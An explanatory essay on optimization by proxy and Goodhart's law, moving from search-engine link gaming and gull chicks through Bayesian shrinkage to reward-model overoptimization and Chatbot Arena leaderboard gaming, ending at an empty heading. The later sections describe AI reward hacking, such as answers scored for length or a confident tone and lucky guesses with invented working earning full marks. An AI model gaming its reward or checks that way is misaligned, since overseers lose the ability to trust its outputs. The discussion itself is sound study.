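# Optimization by proxy: why a measurable stand-in for quality gets gamed once it drives rankings

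## What optimization by proxy is and where the idea came from

Optimization by proxy happens when someone has to find the best items in a very large set but has no practical way to measure quality, so they score something measurable that usually goes with it. Once the makers of the items notice this, they have a reason to produce the measurable thing by itself, and the score becomes a less reliable guide to quality. Alexandros Marinos, then a doctoral student, named the pattern in a 2010 article written partly with his supervisor, Paul Krause. His main example was Google's search engine, but he thought the pattern extended well beyond the web, to sales bonuses, research funders who count publications and citations, and employers who judge applicants by the name of their university.

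A firm has four hundred applications for one post and a day to deal with them. It wants someone who will do the job well, but it can't observe this target quality until the person has worked there for some months. So it sorts the applications by university, which serves as the proxy. The firm is the ranker, and the applicants are the ranked parties, since they produce the applications and gain from a place near the top. Some graduates of famous universities will be bad at the job. They are false positives, who have the proxy without the target quality. An excellent worker from a college that nobody in the office has heard of is a false negative. The firm can tolerate both kinds of error as long as good workers are more common among graduates of famous universities. But applicants know about the sorting, and some will work for the degree and skip the learning that used to come with it. Raising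 the proxy without raising the target quality is called gaming, and one reader of the article suggested "spam worker" as a name for a graduate who does it.

### The herring gull and the striped rod

Marinos introduced the idea with the example of herring gull chicks, which beg by pecking at the red patch on a parent's yellow beak, prompting the parent to bring up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks a range of models to find out what they were responding to, and found that they would peck at a beak with no bird attached. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that an extremely long, thin bill drew more pecks than an ordinary one. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, by Hailman, later built on this result. In the same 1950 work, Tinbergen and Perdeck found that chicks pecked faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a parent's bill,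 as Ross-Smith (2009) recounts in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Biologists call an object like the rod a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a response more strongly than the natural object does.

Marinos concluded that the chick follows a simple rule, pecking at anything long, thin, red and high in contrast, and has no inborn idea of a mother. In a gull colony the rule rarely fails, because the only thing nearby that fits the description is a parent with food. It fails when a person presents a painted stick, but no gull has a reason to make one. Parent and chick both gain when the chick eats, so there is no pressure for the proxy to diverge from the target quality, and Marinos counted the gulls as a case where a proxy stays reliable.

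In Tinbergen's original data, though, the chicks pecked most at a model with a black patch. He attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) tested the experiment both ways. The chicks lost interest in the red-patched model disproportionately when it was shown more often, but pecked at it most when all the models were shown equally often. Tinbergen's adjustment was therefore about right, although he never ran the experiment that would have justified it.

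It is less clear why the striped rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's beak as a crouching chick would see it, from below. Ross-Smith tested this on 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species, the lesser black-backed gull, using a card model of the head in profile, another of its underside, and a striped rod. She found little support for the idea, but some evidence that the rod appeals to the chicks' food preferences: given a choice of things to eat, they went for items that were thin, red or striped. On that reading, the chick mistakes the rod for a worm rather than a parent's beak. Marinos's comparison still holds, because a few simple features still stand in for a meal. But the chicks also quickly adjusted their pecking with experience, so the rule is a starting point and less fixed than he suggested.

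### The argument of 2010

Marinos wrote that much of his material had already appeared at Web Science 2010, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, in a version that ended with a section on remedies. WebSci10's *Conference Program* (2010) does not list him or Krause as a speaker, so the paper was probably a poster. The conference kept separate proceedings for posters.

His argument begins with a shortage of computing power. A search engine has to rank billions of pages, and in 2010 no method could judge whether a page was useful with the little computation available for each one. PageRank, Google's original method, used links instead, giving a page a high score if other high-scoring pages linked to it. Links carry information about a page's quality because a good page attracts the attention of people who write about the same subject, and some of them link to it (a passage mostly by Krause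 puts this in terms of probability). The shortcut worked well enough for search engines to displace the website directories that human editors compiled.

According to Marinos, it worked because people originally linked to pages they wanted their readers to see. No important ranking counted links yet, so nobody had anything to gain from adding links just to move a page up.

Publishing the results changed that. Site owners could now see that links brought visitors, so they began to want links whether or not anyone admired their pages, and then to manufacture them, for instance with farms of sites that exist only to link. This happens only if the ranked parties control some of the data that the ranker uses and gain from a distorted result. The gulls meet neither condition. Where both hold, ranking by the proxy leads the ranked parties to find ways to score well without having the target quality.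 False positives then multiply, and the proxy becomes less correlated with that quality.

The weakest step in Marinos's argument is his assumption that a proxy that is easy to compute is also easy to fake. That does not follow. A computer can check a password instantly, but guessing a good one may take longer than anybody has. Marinos knew of the exception and pointed to NP-complete problems, where a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows a fast way to find one. He saw in them some hope for better proxies, but said that the proxies then in use were not of that kind. He is surely right about links, but the whole pattern then depends on how hard a proxy is to fake, which has to be checked case by case.

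The result is an arms race between the ranker, who controls the algorithm, and the ranked parties, who control part of its input. Marinos thought the ranked parties had the advantage, because a site owner can put many hours of human and machine work into one page, while the search engine has only a moment to judge it. The engineers therefore target the common and obvious tricks and knowingly let subtle ones pass. They can still take site owners by surprise, and they have the final say. In theory, the race could end well, with a proxy so close to the target quality that a page would have to be good to score well. Marinos did not expect this. He argued that a ranker with enough computing power to get there could have assessed quality directly.

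Marinos's worst case was a page that exists to carry advertisements. Its author fills it with words that people search for, and three parties in turn then judge it by a proxy. The search engine ranks it by its measurable features. The searcher, who sees only a title and a two-line extract, clicks because those look relevant. The advertiser, who has bought space by keyword, pays to appear on a page it would never have picked by hand. The page's owner gets the money, which Marinos thought honest publishers would otherwise have earned. He reported that one company, Demand Media, was paying about $5 an article and expecting its writers to research and write five an hour. A reader who worked in search-engine optimization, the trade of raising pages in search results, wrote that people in the trade already saw their work more or less this way, and was surprised only to see Google described as the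 side with less computing power available.

### Older laws and a newer comparison

Marinos had searched for earlier statements of the idea and found none, but his readers found three from the mid-1970s, and he added links to them.

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". His sentence is about the controller and doesn't specify who or what causes the collapse. According to Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, an indicator that weighs heavily in decisions will become corrupt and will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is about forecasting. A relationship estimated under one policy is a poor guide to the effects of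 another because people make different choices when the policy changes, even if nobody cheats. Optimization by proxy is narrower than any of these. It concerns sorting many items by a rule that is easy to apply, and it explains both why the proxy is used and who causes it to fail.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give Goodhart's and Campbell's original wording and distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Extreme scores may come from conditions in which the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The controller's own intervention can break that relationship. Another party with different aims can also break it, and Marinos's argument is mostly about this last case, which they call adversarial. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance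 metrics, and peacock tails*, John and colleagues (2024) proposed "proxy failure" as a common name for such effects in biology and society. The term covers partial as well as total divergence.

Optimizing a proxy can do harm even without an opponent, as Neth shows with a numerical example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the example, only happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, matter, and the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximizes happiness alone. If they start with 3 of each, they can raise happiness to about 4.25, but only by giving up all the beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If they start with 2 of each, the same policy raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, so whether the proxy does harm depends on the starting point.

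Marinos compared the decline of the web to a well-known thought experiment about artificial intelligence, in which a powerful machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. He argued that the web's decline was a real, small-scale case of the same thing. PageRank could not distinguish true positives from false ones, and it was reshaping the web against the wishes of almost everyone involved, even with Google, advertisers, publishers and users all keeping watch. Alex Flint, one of the article's readers, objected that Google's engineers are free to correct the flaws behind its bad effects, whereas the fear about AI is of a system that people can neither outwit nor modify. Marinos conceded that Google could not be a full example, but maintained that constant supervision had not prevented measurable harm that nobody intended. The paperclip machine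 looks closer to Neth's example than to search spam, since its own optimization does the damage and no ranked party has to game anything.

### Is there anything other than a proxy?

Another reader thought that Marinos had misidentified the obstacle. This reader wrote that computing power is much cheaper than human labour, and that search engines did not assess quality directly because nobody knew how to write a program that would do it, however long it ran. Marinos answered that cost does matter at Google's scale, where each of billions of pages can have only a small share of the machines. But he agreed that defining quality was the harder problem, and the article now names both limits. Faster computers will bring the proxy closer to the target quality if the limit is cost, but not if the problem is how to define quality.

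Flint objected more fundamentally that he could not see how optimization by proxy differed from drawing conclusions from evidence. Any search engine has to infer a page's usefulness from something, he argued, and even a superintelligence could not observe usefulness directly. Marinos replied that people looking through a set of PageRank's results would mostly agree on which ones were false positives, so human judgement could serve as the standard. A third reader similarly said that the word "proxy" makes sense when a shortcut is compared with another measure that tracks the quality much more closely. Flint responded that people also judge a page from evidence, only with better methods, so the advice to get rid of the proxy amounts to gathering more and different evidence and reasoning from it better.

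He seems to be right about this, and Marinos more or less accepted it. A false positive is then an item that a slower, more careful judge would reject, and the target quality is whatever that judge would look for. The objection does less harm to the rest of the argument, which requires ranked parties who can alter the evidence and profit from doing so, but not a ranker with direct access to quality. The height of a column of mercury has remained a good proxy for temperature for centuries because there is no ranked party that profits from a high reading.

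## How a score is turned into a judgement of quality

A thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand, and anyone who reads one infers the heat from the height of the mercury. In his passage of the 2010 article, Krause described PageRank in the same terms. Quality causes links, but the search engine can measure only the links and has to infer the quality from them.

An engineer can take pages that careful judges have called good and measure what share of them have plenty of links. This gives the likelihood, the probability of the proxy given the quality. A searcher cares about the posterior, the probability that a page is good given that it has plenty of links. The two can be very different. For example, most professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play professional basketball. To calculate the posterior from the likelihood, the ranker also needs the prior,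 which in the simplest case is the share of all pages that are good, regardless of their links.

### A thousand pages

Suppose a search engine holds 1,000 pages on a subject, and 100 of them are good. A page passes if it has more than a certain number of links. If 80% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones pass, that is 80 good pages and 90 bad ones, so a page that passes has an 80/170, or 47%, chance of being good.

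This is worse than most people would guess from a proxy that correctly classifies 80% of good pages and 90% of bad ones. Bad pages outnumber good ones by nine to one, so even the small fraction that pass are a lot of pages. The proxy is still much better than picking a page at random, which would give a good one 10% of the time, and only 20 of the 830 pages that fail are good.

Now suppose that only 2% of the pages are good and the proxy is unchanged. It passes 16 of the 20 good pages and 98 of the 980 bad ones, so only 14% of the passing pages are good. The 47% therefore depended on the share of good pages as well as on the proxy, and a figure measured on one set of pages may not hold for another, or for the same set a few years later if that share has changed.

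Bayes' rule is the same count in symbols, with a vertical bar that means "given":

P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) / P(pass)

P(good) is the prior, 0.10. P(pass | good) is the likelihood, 0.80. P(pass) is the share of all pages that pass, good and bad together, which is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.17. P(good | pass) is therefore 0.08/0.17, or 47% again. The rule holds because we can calculate the share of pages that are both good and passing in two ways. It equals the share that are good times the fraction of those that pass, P(good) × P(pass | good), and also the share that pass times the fraction of those that are good, P(pass) × P(good | pass). Setting these products equal and dividing by P(pass) gives the rule.

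A second form uses odds, meaning the probability that a page is good divided by the probability that it is bad:

P(good | pass) / P(bad | pass) = [P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)] × [P(good) / P(bad)]

P(pass) cancels because it is the denominator in the probabilities for both good and bad pages. The last bracket holds the prior odds, here 1 to 9, and the bracket before it holds the likelihood ratio, 0.80/0.10 = 8. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 8 to 9, so the probability that a page that passes is good is 8/17, or 47%. When 2% of the pages are good, the prior odds are 1 to 49 and the posterior odds are 8 to 49, so the probability is 8/57, or 14%.

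The odds form is useful because it expresses everything the proxy contributes as one number, the likelihood ratio. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (D'Agostini and Esposito, 2020) works through the example of a cheap Covid-19 antibody test that detected 98% of infected people but also flagged 12% of uninfected people. The test catches a far larger share of its targets than the link count does, but it is hardly any better as evidence because its likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.12, or about 8.2. A person who tests positive has a 47.6% probability of being infected if 10% of the population is infected, and a 7.6% probability if 1% is.

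When good items are rare, keeping bad ones out improves the mix of items that pass more than letting every good one in. In the first example, if all the good pages passed instead of 80%, the share of good pages among those that pass would rise only from 47% to 53%. If 5% of the bad pages passed instead of 10%, it would rise to 64%.

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. Two positive results on the antibody test would multiply the odds by about 67 and raise the probability of infection from 10% to 88%. But D'Agostini and Esposito doubted that anyone could count the same test twice. If something else in a person's blood caused the first positive result, it would probably cause the second too. Links have the same weakness, since ten links from friends who all read one another may reflect a single opinion.

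### Scores and shrinkage

Most rankers work with a graded score and have no pass mark. The simplest model treats an item's score as its true quality plus a random error. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule reduces to this:

estimated quality = average + reliability × (score − average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If reliability is 1, the estimate of an item's quality is its score. If it is 0, the score is pure noise, and the best guess for every item is the average of all the items, which comes from the prior. At values in between, the estimate falls between the score and the average. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage.

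An item's average customer rating becomes more reliable as the number of ratings grows, because random errors tend to cancel out. With *n* ratings, its reliability is *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *k* is the variance of individual ratings around an item's true quality divided by the variance of true quality across items. Using this reliability to pull the item's average toward the average for all items gives the same result as adding *k* imaginary ratings equal to that overall average.

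Suppose the average rating is 4.0 out of 5 and the prior is worth ten ratings. A product rated 5.0 by three customers has a reliability of 3/13, or 0.23, so its estimated quality is 4.0 + 0.23 × 1.0 = 4.23. Another product, rated 4.7 by 2,000 customers, has a reliability of 0.995 and an estimated quality of 4.70. Shrinkage therefore ranks the second product well ahead of the first, even though the first has the higher plain average.

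The same formula orders the best-rated list in Anime News Network's *Anime Top 10*, where users of an anime website rate titles out of ten. It adds 13 votes to each title at 7.4713, the average across all titles. Before this shrinkage, *Frieren: Beyond Journey's End* has 9.09 from 671 votes and leads *Fullmetal Alchemist: Brotherhood*, which has 9.08 from 6,168. Shrinkage lowers the scores to 9.06 and 9.07, which puts *Fullmetal Alchemist: Brotherhood* ahead.

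A hundredth of a point hardly matters, but shrinkage changes the scores of titles with few votes much more. The site also publishes a list without shrinkage, where the highest title shown is *Journal with Witch*, with 9.24 from nine votes. It is officially 37th because the site ranks but doesn't display the 36 titles above it, which each have fewer than four votes. The list with shrinkage leaves out titles with fewer than 13 votes, but its formula would have given *Journal with Witch* about 8.2.

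The site uses 13 as both the minimum number of votes and the weight of the prior. In theory the two are unrelated, since the right weight depends on how much users disagree about a single title compared with how much the titles really differ. The weight makes little difference to titles with thousands of votes, but it largely determines the result for a title with 20.

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tested shrinkage on data where the right answers later became available. They took the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players after each had batted 45 times in the 1970 season, and used them to predict the players' averages for the rest of the season. Their formula moved each player's early average about 79% of the way toward the group average, on a transformed scale that evens out the random error. This reduced the total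 squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

Roberto Clemente was one of the three players whose estimates got slightly worse. He had started at .400, the formula lowered his estimate to .290, and he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris pointed out that Clemente's record in other years already showed he was an exceptional hitter. The average of the 18 players was a poor prior for him, and anyone who followed baseball had a better one.

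### When the prior changes the order

The formula made the estimates much more accurate but didn't change the ranking of the 18 batters. Each had batted 45 times, so the formula moved every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the average, which kept them in the same order.

The same is true whenever all the items come from one population and the proxy is equally reliable for each of them. The odds form then multiplies every item's likelihood ratio by the same prior odds, a positive constant, so the order doesn't change. Under these conditions, a search engine can sort pages correctly without an estimate of how many are good, but it needs that prior to calculate how far to trust the top of its list. With the link count above, nearly half of the passing pages are good in one case and only one in seven in the other, though the ranker would sort the pages identically in both.

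Shrinkage can change the order when some scores rest on less evidence than others. In a second example, Efron and Morris looked at toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. They measured how far the number of positive blood tests was above or below the number predicted from the ages of the people tested. City 1 ranked first with an excess of 29.3%, but its sample was so small that the standard error was 30.4 percentage points. City 2 had an excess of 21.4% and a standard error of 3.9 points. Shrinkage cut City 1's excess to 3.5% and City 2's only to 19.2%, so City 2 moved up to first and City 1 fell to twelfth. City 36 had ranked last, at 66.5% below the predicted number, but shrinkage moved it to 14.0% below and out of last place.

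This problem arises in hospital rankings every year. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators*, a study of sepsis care in Germany, notes that hospitals with few cases show extreme death rates by chance more often. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, therefore shrinks each hospital's death rate towards the average of all hospitals before comparing it with the rate predicted from its patients' condition, as *Association Between Spending and Survival of Chronic Heart Failure* describes. This protects a small hospital from a run of bad luck, but it also makes a dangerous one look close to ordinary, at least until it has treated enough patients to show otherwise. If small hospitals do worse on the whole, perhaps from lack of practice, the average of all hospitals is too generous a prior for them.

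The order can also change when the items come from groups that differ in quality. Suppose that a research funder scores applications out of 100 with a reliability of 0.5. Applications to one programme average 60, and those to another average 40. An application that scores 70 in the first programme has an estimated quality of 65, while one that scores 80 in the second has an estimated quality of 60, so the application with the lower score ranks higher. This is correct only if the averages reflect a real difference in quality. If the second programme just has harsher reviewers, its 80 is the more impressive score and the adjustment makes the ranking worse. When the items are people, the method also marks someone down for the record of others, which many would call unfair even where the arithmetic is right.

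When items differ in their evidence or their group, it is sensible to estimate each item's quality before sorting. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends ranking by posterior averages instead of raw estimates, largely because raw estimates overrate whichever item ranks first.

### When the highest score isn't the best

Even with one population and equal evidence, sorting by score assumes that a higher score is always better evidence of quality. This is true exactly when the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a good item would get a given score divided by the probability that a bad item would, rises with the score. The item with the highest score is then also the most likely to be good. If the ratio falls somewhere on the scale, an item with a middling score can be more likely to be good than one with a higher score.

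The condition is easy to overlook because the bell-curve model satisfies it. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed how a small chance of a faulty procedure can violate it. Their main example is a police line-up in which each witness sees a suspect among five other people. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness in a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

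Suppose ten witnesses see the line-up and, before any of them speaks, the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. With these figures, the probability of guilt is above 99% if six of them pick the suspect, but only 59% if all ten do. Ten witnesses who are each right about half the time would very rarely all pick even a guilty suspect, so a unanimous result probably comes from a biased line-up, which is no evidence of guilt. Gunn and colleagues also found that when every witness agrees, the probability never reaches 95%, however many witnesses there are. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three unanimous witnesses.

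They saw the same reasoning in an ancient Jewish rule under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted guilty. The Talmud gives a different reason, that the court had to delay sentencing in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

The size of the drop depends on assuming that the bias affects every witness at once and that a biased line-up carries no information. If a biased line-up carried a little information, the probability of guilt would fall and then rise again as more witnesses agreed. So whether a perfect score is suspicious depends on how rarely honest items achieve one and whether a single fault could raise all the components of the score together. Nobody in the example has to cheat, and the same problem can affect a ranker whose scores come from several sources with a common weakness.

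### How well does the ranker know the proxy?

So far we have assumed that the ranker knows exactly how often good and bad pages pass. In practice, someone has to estimate these rates from a sample. Krause wrote in 2010 that a ranker who relies on a proxy needs to know how closely it correlates with quality and how confident to be in that figure. He called this confidence a second-order probability, meaning a probability attached to another probability.

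The uncertainty makes little difference when judging a single item. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages, of which 100 are good, suppose the engineers don't know whether bad pages pass 5% or 15% of the time and think the two rates equally likely. A page that passes still has a 47% probability of being good, because the calculation uses only the average of the two rates, which is 10%.

For the list as a whole, the engineers would be wrong to expect about 47% good pages, since they will get a clearly better list or a clearly worse one. If 5% of bad pages pass, that lets in 45 of them, and 64% of the passing pages are good. If 15% pass, that lets in 135, and only 37% of the passing pages are good. A bigger list doesn't help, because luck with individual pages evens out over thousands of them, but a mistake about the pass rate affects them all in the same direction.

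D'Agostini and Esposito found the same contrast with the antibody test. Its false-positive rate had been measured on only 200 people known to be uninfected, so they estimated it as 11.5% with a standard uncertainty of 2.2 percentage points. Accounting for the uncertainty in both of the test's rates changed one person's probability of infection after a positive result only from 48.6% to 49.0%. For a group of 10,000 people that included exactly 1,000 infected, the predicted number of positive results stayed at 2,013, but its uncertainty grew from about 31 to about 200.

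The problem is worse if the prior is also unknown. Suppose that 125 of the 1,000 pages pass. One would expect this count if 10% of the pages are good and bad ones pass 5% of the time, but also if only 3.6% are good and bad ones pass 10% of the time. In the first case 64% of the passing pages are good, and in the second 23%. The pass count alone can't distinguish the two cases, however many pages the engine checks.

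In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for Covid-19 antibodies, and 50 of them, or 1.5%, were positive. After adjusting for the make-up of their sample, the researchers estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had had the virus, which implied that it was much less deadly than people had thought. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the results in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. The test had given 2 false positives among 401 people known to be free of antibodies. That suggests a false positive rate of about 0.5%, but with so few errors to go on, the true rate could be high enough to account for nearly all 50 positives. They concluded that the share of people who had had the virus could be anything from 0 to 1.8%.

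The obvious remedy is to check the test on more people whose status is already known. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) reports that the study's team gathered 2,953 further measurements on known negatives, bringing the total above 3,300. But the new data came from several studies, and Gelman and Carpenter objected to pooling them because the error rates differed between studies by more than chance would explain. When they let the rates vary, but assumed they did not vary much, the range was 0.1% to 2.1%. With a looser assumption, the upper end rose to 16%, because only three studies had measured how often the test detected real cases.

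A search engine's known negatives are pages that careful judges have already rejected. Suppose it has 400 of them and 40 pass. The measured pass rate is 10%, with a margin of about three percentage points. If 2% of all pages are good, the share of good pages among those that pass could be from 11% to 19%. A few thousand rejected pages would narrow that range considerably, but only if they resemble the bad pages the engine is ranking now.

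## Why the highest scorers are overrated even when nobody cheats

Roberto Clemente was batting .400 after 45 at-bats, but he couldn't keep it up. Most players who lead a table that early are good and have also been lucky. Picking the highest score selects for both, because an error that raises a score improves an item's rank as much as real quality does.

Suppose a ranker scores 100 items whose quality follows a bell curve, and each score is the item's quality plus an independent error that varies just as much. If the standard deviation of quality is one unit, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units, because variances add. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.5 units above average. But quality accounts for only half the variance in the scores, so the top scorer's true quality is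 on average only about 1.8 units above the mean, and the rest of its lead is luck. The best of the 100 items has a quality about 2.5 units above the mean and usually ranks below first place.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it the most basic form of Goodhart's law, because selecting for high scores on any inexact measure also selects for error. Decision analysts know it as the optimizer's curse, from a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

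The winner's curse doesn't depend on bell curves. The winning score is at least as high as the truly best item's score, so on average it is at least as high as that item's quality. No item has higher quality, so the winning score exceeds the winner's own quality on average, unless the errors are too small ever to change who wins. Shrinkage corrects the estimate, but it doesn't change which item ranks first when all the scores are equally reliable.

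### When harder selection stops helping

Ranking by a noisy score can still select good items, even though it overrates them. If quality and noise have equal variances, the highest scorer among 10 items has a true quality of about 1.1 on average, compared with about 1.8 among 100 and 2.3 among 1,000. The exaggeration grows just as fast. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post about how to model Goodhart's law, passes on John Maxwell's advice to maximize the proxy as hard as possible if the noise is unrelated to quality and roughly constant in size.

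The advice can fail if the noise isn't constant. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of items and 3 for the other 1%, which were measured badly, and the ranker can't tell which items those are. An item that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 2.2. At a score of 4 it falls to 1.8, and at 5 to 0.65, because almost every item that scores 5 was measured badly. Ten unanimous witnesses were less convincing than six for much the same reason. The top scorer among 100 items has a true quality of about 1.9 on average, and the top scorer among 1,000 only about 1.25.

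Errors can also have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose quality still follows a bell curve, but the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. A score of 10 could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, but only about one item in 3.5 million has a quality of 5 or more, while one in 100 has an error of 10 or more. Nearly every score of 10 therefore belongs to a fairly ordinary item with a huge error, and the expected quality is about 0.3. At a score of 100 it is about 0.03, so choosing only items with extreme scores is hardly better than picking at random. If quality has the heavier tail, an extreme score is nearly all quality.

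In these examples the error is unrelated to quality, so a better item always has at least as good a chance of coming top as a worse one. On average, picking the top scorer therefore does no worse than picking at random. It would do worse only if higher scores came at the expense of quality.

*Constructing Goodhart* retells the old story of Soviet factories that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because planners judged the factories by how many they made. Installing more machines raises the count without changing the nails, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to install. A smaller mould raises the count by shrinking the nails, which helps if they were too big and does harm otherwise, much as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. A planner who only ranks existing factories runs a similar risk, because the factory that makes the most nails may well make the smallest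 ones.

The link between proxy and quality can also break down at very high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. It can happen when someone fits too simple a model to ordinary cases. Suppose quality is *x* − *x*²/20, where *x* is the proxy, and nobody has yet observed an *x* above 2. In that range, quality rises almost in a straight line. But it peaks at *x* = 10, returns to zero at 20 and is negative beyond that. The measuring instrument may also fail, as in one of their examples, a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.

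*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate this turning point in advance, and concludes that there should be a limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI. The paper is right that data on *x* from 0 to 2 wouldn't reveal a peak at 10. But someone who can check the real quality of a few top items will still notice when it starts to fall, although Maier and colleagues fear this would be too late with a powerful enough system.

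### Choosing the best of *n* answers

AI researchers have seen quality start to fall in experiments. Training a chatbot requires scoring far more answers than people can read, so developers ask people to compare a sample of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which ones people prefer. This prediction is the proxy for quality. The simplest way to use it is best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI reported that WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions, did better with the best of 64 answers than with reinforcement learning.

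Best-of-*n* has the advantage that one can calculate exactly how much optimization it applies. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each answer is after selection with how likely it was before. Keeping only answers from the top 1/*n* of the distribution would give a divergence of log *n*. Best-of-*n* gives slightly less:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

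To see why, let *u* be the fraction of possible answers that score below a given one. For a random answer, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1, while for the best of *n* random answers the density is *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1). KL is the logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, averaged over the selected answers. This equals log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*, and that average is −1/*n*.

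With natural logarithms, the measure is in nats. It grows with the logarithm of *n*, so picking the best of 4 answers comes to 0.6 nats and picking the best of 64 to only 3.2. OpenAI found that in tasks such as summarizing text, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by best-of-*n* would require about 60,000 answers to each question.

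In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, because paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimized against those. The proxy scores kept rising, while the large model's score, which served as the true score, rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the true score followed the curve *d*(*α* − *βd*), which peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy model. The true score rose higher when the proxy models were larger or had more training data.

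Constant bell-curve noise can't explain this fall. The lead of the best of *n* grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log *n*, and therefore to *d*, so such noise would make the line less steep but wouldn't produce the −*βd*² term. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that strong optimization pushes a model toward kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, and that surface features such as length or a confident tone dominate the scores of those answers.

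Wang and colleagues extend this to newer training methods that replace the reward model with an AI judge or an automatic checker. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a maths problem gives full marks to both a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented working. They attribute all these failures to compressing many human aims into one number. Their hypothesis explains why quality starts to fall, but as stated it gives no way to calculate at what point.

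### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies also choose the best of *n* when they decide which version of a model to release, and this can affect public rankings. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that opened in 2023. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one model beats another depend only on the gap between their scores. A model with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of winning, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of the time.

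*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies tested many versions of a model on Arena under code names, then published only the score of the version they preferred. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on Arena. Their audit covered 2 million comparisons and 243 public models from 42 developers.

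Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the team collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. (Arena discards votes on conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so this didn't affect the ranking.) They identified 64 private models. Meta had 27 of them, in the months before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 and Amazon 7, while university laboratories had none. Another 16 versions on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so a few attributions may be mistaken, and the team couldn't attribute another 14 models.

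The team then tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, and two submissions are too few to measure a bias, but a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise.

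The researchers also simulated how much testing more versions raises the best score. In the body of the paper, the gain is about 50 points for 20 versions, but in a summary box it is about 100 points for only 10. Arena replied that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

### Luck or a better model?

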